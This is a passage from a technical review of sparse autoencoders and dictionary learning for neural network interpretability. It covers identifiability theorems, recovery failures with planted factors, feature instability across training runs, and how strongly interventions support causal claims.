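*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives a general theorem that, for n directions, a suitably chosen set of k·C(n, k)² codes determines, up to order and scale, any dictionary that meets the spark condition. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from n. The set contains 72,200 codes when n = 20 and k = 2, and about 10³⁶³ when n = 16,384 and k = 64.

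That number is sufficient but may not be necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) reviews an alternative theorem that needs only k + 1 samples for each combination of k directions. The theorem still requires every combination to occur, and the 2018 paper objects that another of its conditions practically assumes uniqueness. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, errors in the dictionary and codes stay within a chosen tolerance.

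For TopK autoencoders, *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a proof that the features are unique, up to order and scale, if the codes are exactly sparse and the reconstruction error is zero. In practice the error is often large. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained.

### Three targets

A dictionary's directions could correspond to any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

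| Target | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Directions that describe the activations | Accurate reconstruction from few active units, and the same directions in repeated runs |
| Variables that the network uses to compute its output | Interventions that change one direction and measure the effect on the output |
| Latent factors of the world | A match with known factors, or an identifiability theorem whose assumptions hold |

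The targets differ even in the network trained on the sum of two coins. With c = 1, its hidden layer is h = (√2·x1, x2), and exactly one coordinate is nonzero for each input. A dictionary with one non-negative unit for each sign of each coordinate therefore reconstructs the layer perfectly using one active unit per input. But the second coordinate has zero output weight, so its direction describes the activations without affecting the output. The first direction affects the output, but it represents z1 + z2, which is not a latent factor.

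Linear ICA would return z1 and z2 from the same layer, because h is an invertible linear mixture of them. The ICA solution and the axes both reconstruct h perfectly, but the two ICA coefficients are always nonzero. With directions of length 1, the average sparsity penalty (for λ = 1, ignoring signs) is 2.45 for the ICA solution and 1.71 for the axes, so training a sparse autoencoder would favor the axes. ICA looks for independent components and a sparse autoencoder looks for sparse ones, and reconstruction error can't show which method has found the latent factors.

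Researchers can run ICA in this way on any layer, including embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or passages. ICA returns at most as many components as the layer has dimensions, so it can't recover every feature of a layer in superposition. It can still give different networks a common set of axes, which is how Nelson and colleagues used it.

### When autoencoders miss planted factors

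Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model in which the latent factors are known. Independent, non-negative factors z, each zero with probability S, produce the activations a = Wz. Overlapping columns of W form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in toy models of superposition. The autoencoder has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Cui and colleagues prove that using Wᵀ as the encoder minimises the reconstruction error. The code is then ReLU(WᵀWz), which can differ considerably from z:

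| How the layer stores the factors | True factors | Recovered code |
|---|---|---|
| z1 alone, z2 and z3 in opposite directions | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| All three in a plane, 120 degrees apart | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

In the first row, the layer holds only the difference between z2 and z3. The recovered code reconstructs the activations exactly, but two of its factors are wrong and z1 appears strongest. A better decoder wouldn't help, because the factors (0.5, 0.2, 0) would have produced the same activations.

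In the second row, the encoder also fails to find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which would reconstruct these activations exactly with two active units. Even that code differs from the true one, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount to every factor leaves the activations unchanged.

Both problems arise only when overlapping factors are active together. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1, and that the solution is unique if there are as many units as factors. The condition on S is demanding, because even if each of 10,000 factors is active only 0.1% of the time, ten are active at once on average. For less sparse factors, they suggest giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more factors, which improved interpretability in their experiments.

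A sparsity penalty can cause errors when factors form a hierarchy. Suppose a layer stores "animal" and "dog" in perpendicular directions, and every dog is also an animal. Representing a dog with both directions incurs a penalty of 2, whereas using a single unit pointing halfway between them incurs only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore uses the combined unit for dogs, and its "animal" unit does not activate for them. Bal cites work by Chanin and colleagues that found this failure, called absorption, in autoencoders trained on language models. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not remove it.

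### Agreement across seeds and widths

In real networks, researchers often check whether separately trained autoencoders find the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 units, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful decomposition of activation space but not a complete list of what the model uses.

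In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if its cosine with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many directions recurred in almost every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but this doesn't contradict their result because they used a different model and a larger dictionary.

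A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an angle of 45 degrees. By this standard, x1 in the coin example would count as the same direction as z1, even though it blends both factors equally.

The unstable features also contributed less to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of features from the reconstruction and passed the result back to the model. Removing unstable features had little effect, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

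Although the unstable directions rarely recur individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they span similar subspaces in different runs. They suggest that each run picks different axes within a shared region, as in the example of two directions that are always active together. They reproduced this effect with planted factors that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's dimension, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily.

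The features also depend on the dictionary's width. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Leask and colleagues in which features from a dictionary of one width broke down into features from a dictionary of another width. This makes it hard to treat the features at any one width as the network's basic units.

### Recovered directions that never activate

In a simulation, researchers usually count a factor as recovered if some dictionary direction has a high absolute cosine with the factor's true direction. Bal tested whether the unit with that dictionary direction also responds to the factor. The test network compressed 32 sparse factors into an eight-dimensional layer, and training gave 22 of the factors usable directions. Bal trained two 128-unit TopK autoencoders on this layer, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13.

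For each factor, Bal presented inputs with only that factor active, switched off the matching unit, and compared the drop in the factor's output with the average change in the other outputs. In the good autoencoder, all 22 factors matched a unit with a cosine of at least 0.90, and the median effect on the target was 134 times the effect on the other outputs. But two of the 22 matching units never activated in 500 samples, so switching them off did nothing. In the poor autoencoder, 18 factors passed the same threshold, and three of their matching units never activated.

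These figures come from a rerun. In the first run, 17 of the poor autoencoder's 22 best matches (77%) never activated. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the threshold, but few of the 22 passed. The number that passed rose sharply in the rerun, so the rate for a poor autoencoder is very uncertain.

Both silent matches in the good autoencoder came from pairs of factors that the network had stored in opposite directions. The directions for factors 1 and 8 were almost exactly opposite, and the autoencoder learned one unit for both, which activated for factor 1 and never for factor 8. Because the score ignores the sign of the cosine, it counted both factors as recovered, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997 for factor 8. Opposite pairs also explained all three silent matches in the poor autoencoder. A signed score would not have counted any of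 these five matches.

However, the silent units could still control the output. When Bal forced the shared unit to a negative value, the output for factor 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. An engineer could therefore use this unit to turn on factor 8, even though a monitor reading the unit would never detect that factor. Successful steering with a direction is therefore not evidence that the direction works for monitoring.

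Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts passed a lower cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of those had a silent unit. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens. The concept directions were estimated from the prompts, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the failures to match.

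### The case for sparse dictionaries

The best evidence for dictionaries comes from interventions. In Bal's good autoencoder, 20 of the 22 matching units responded to the right factor. In GPT-2, removing the stable features clearly worsened predictions, so the model depends on the information they carry.

Shi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who built a dictionary from the directions that most affect a language model's output instead of those that best reconstruct its activations. Sparse combinations of these directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance in the vector for a typical concept. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The result suggests that a sparse dictionary can isolate what matters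 for a behaviour, but the model is proprietary and nobody is known to have replicated the experiment.

Training a dictionary to minimize reconstruction error favors directions with high variance, even if they have little effect on the network's output. In a study by Braun and colleagues, a dictionary trained this way used 593 units for a single high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output, while a dictionary trained to preserve the output used two.

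A more basic objection is that some evaluations measure the method more than the network. Korznikov and colleagues constrained an autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random initial values, and it still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Heap and colleagues got plausible descriptions of features from transformers with random weights. But in a test by Makelov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, a decoder frozen at its initial values did much worse than a trained one at controlling a specific computation with a few edits. Trained dictionaries therefore capture something about the network that the easier tests don't show.

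Correlations with labels are weaker evidence than interventions, even when the statistics are careful. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the 512 most active features from one layer of the language model Pythia-70M on movie reviews. The method compares each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. It selected 129 features as related to sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlations, but a feature unrelated to sentiment could be essential for grammar. The test also can't show that the model uses the 129 selected features.

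### Concept Component Analysis

Sparse autoencoders start from the assumption that activations are sparse combinations of directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start instead from an assumption about how text arises and derive the form of the activations from it. They extend the theorem on next-token prediction from the previous section. Under similar conditions, the last hidden layer for a context x generated by discrete concepts zᵢ is approximately

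h(x) ≈ A·[log p(zᵢ | x)] + b.

The bracket now has one entry for each value of each concept, instead of one for each combination of concepts. Recovering the concepts then means undoing the linear mixture A.

This changes the design of the autoencoder. A concept that is certainly present has a log-probability of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has a log-probability of −6.9. The code is therefore far from zero when a concept is absent, so pushing it towards zero makes no sense. Liu and colleagues instead apply the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the code, which roughly converts log-probabilities back into probabilities. They also replace the encoder's ReLU with a normalisation step.

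One experiment compared the new method with three kinds of sparse autoencoder on word pairs for 27 concepts. A linear classifier trained for each concept estimated its log-probability, and the score was the correlation between this estimate and the learned features. The best version of the new method scored about 0.70 to 0.80 across models, and the sparse autoencoders about 0.60 to 0.70. This comparison favours the new method because sparse autoencoders set most of their outputs to exactly zero, so one of their features could detect a concept perfectly and still correlate imperfectly with a continuous score. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better in nearly all the tests on eight datasets with shifted data.

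The derivation doesn't yet show that the recovered concepts are the true ones. Liu and colleagues cite dictionary-learning theory for uniqueness, but results like the spark condition require a sparse code, and a list of log-probabilities is not sparse. The approximation also has the same weakness as the earlier theorem. Making the tokens more alike shrinks the part of h(x) that the approximation is meant to explain.

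### Interpretability claims and causal identification

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which other answers their evidence does not rule out. They sort claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the lowest rung covers whether a feature correlates with refusal. The next covers whether changing the feature changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the feature had been different.

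On this view, a low autoencoder loss supports only the weakest claim, that the dictionary describes the activations sparsely. Many other dictionaries may have a similar loss. To claim that the features are a unique set of concepts, a researcher needs further conditions that rule out these other dictionaries.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Part of the gap may come from wording, since they treated verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims and researchers may mean less by them. Interventions and counterfactuals, the top two rungs of Pearl's causal ladder, are also closer together inside a network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

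Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, but even when the intervention works perfectly, many other directions may work equally well. In the coin network, the output equals the first hidden coordinate, so adding any of (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −20) to the hidden layer raises the output by 1.

Nanda and colleagues take a more pragmatic view and would judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen tasks, without asking whether it has found the network's true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success may not carry over to new conditions, and point to classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. A pragmatist could answer that this is a reason to test under more conditions. An identifiability theorem doesn't remove that need, since its assumptions may also fail on new data, but researchers can use those assumptions to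 decide what to check. The sparse shift autoencoder, for instance, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, and its guarantee covers only concepts that vary separately across the pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can recover only their combination.

How precisely a researcher must identify the concepts depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification requires the concepts only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, steering requires the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. A dictionary in which some directions change between runs but always span the same subspace could therefore be good enough for steering but not for editing.
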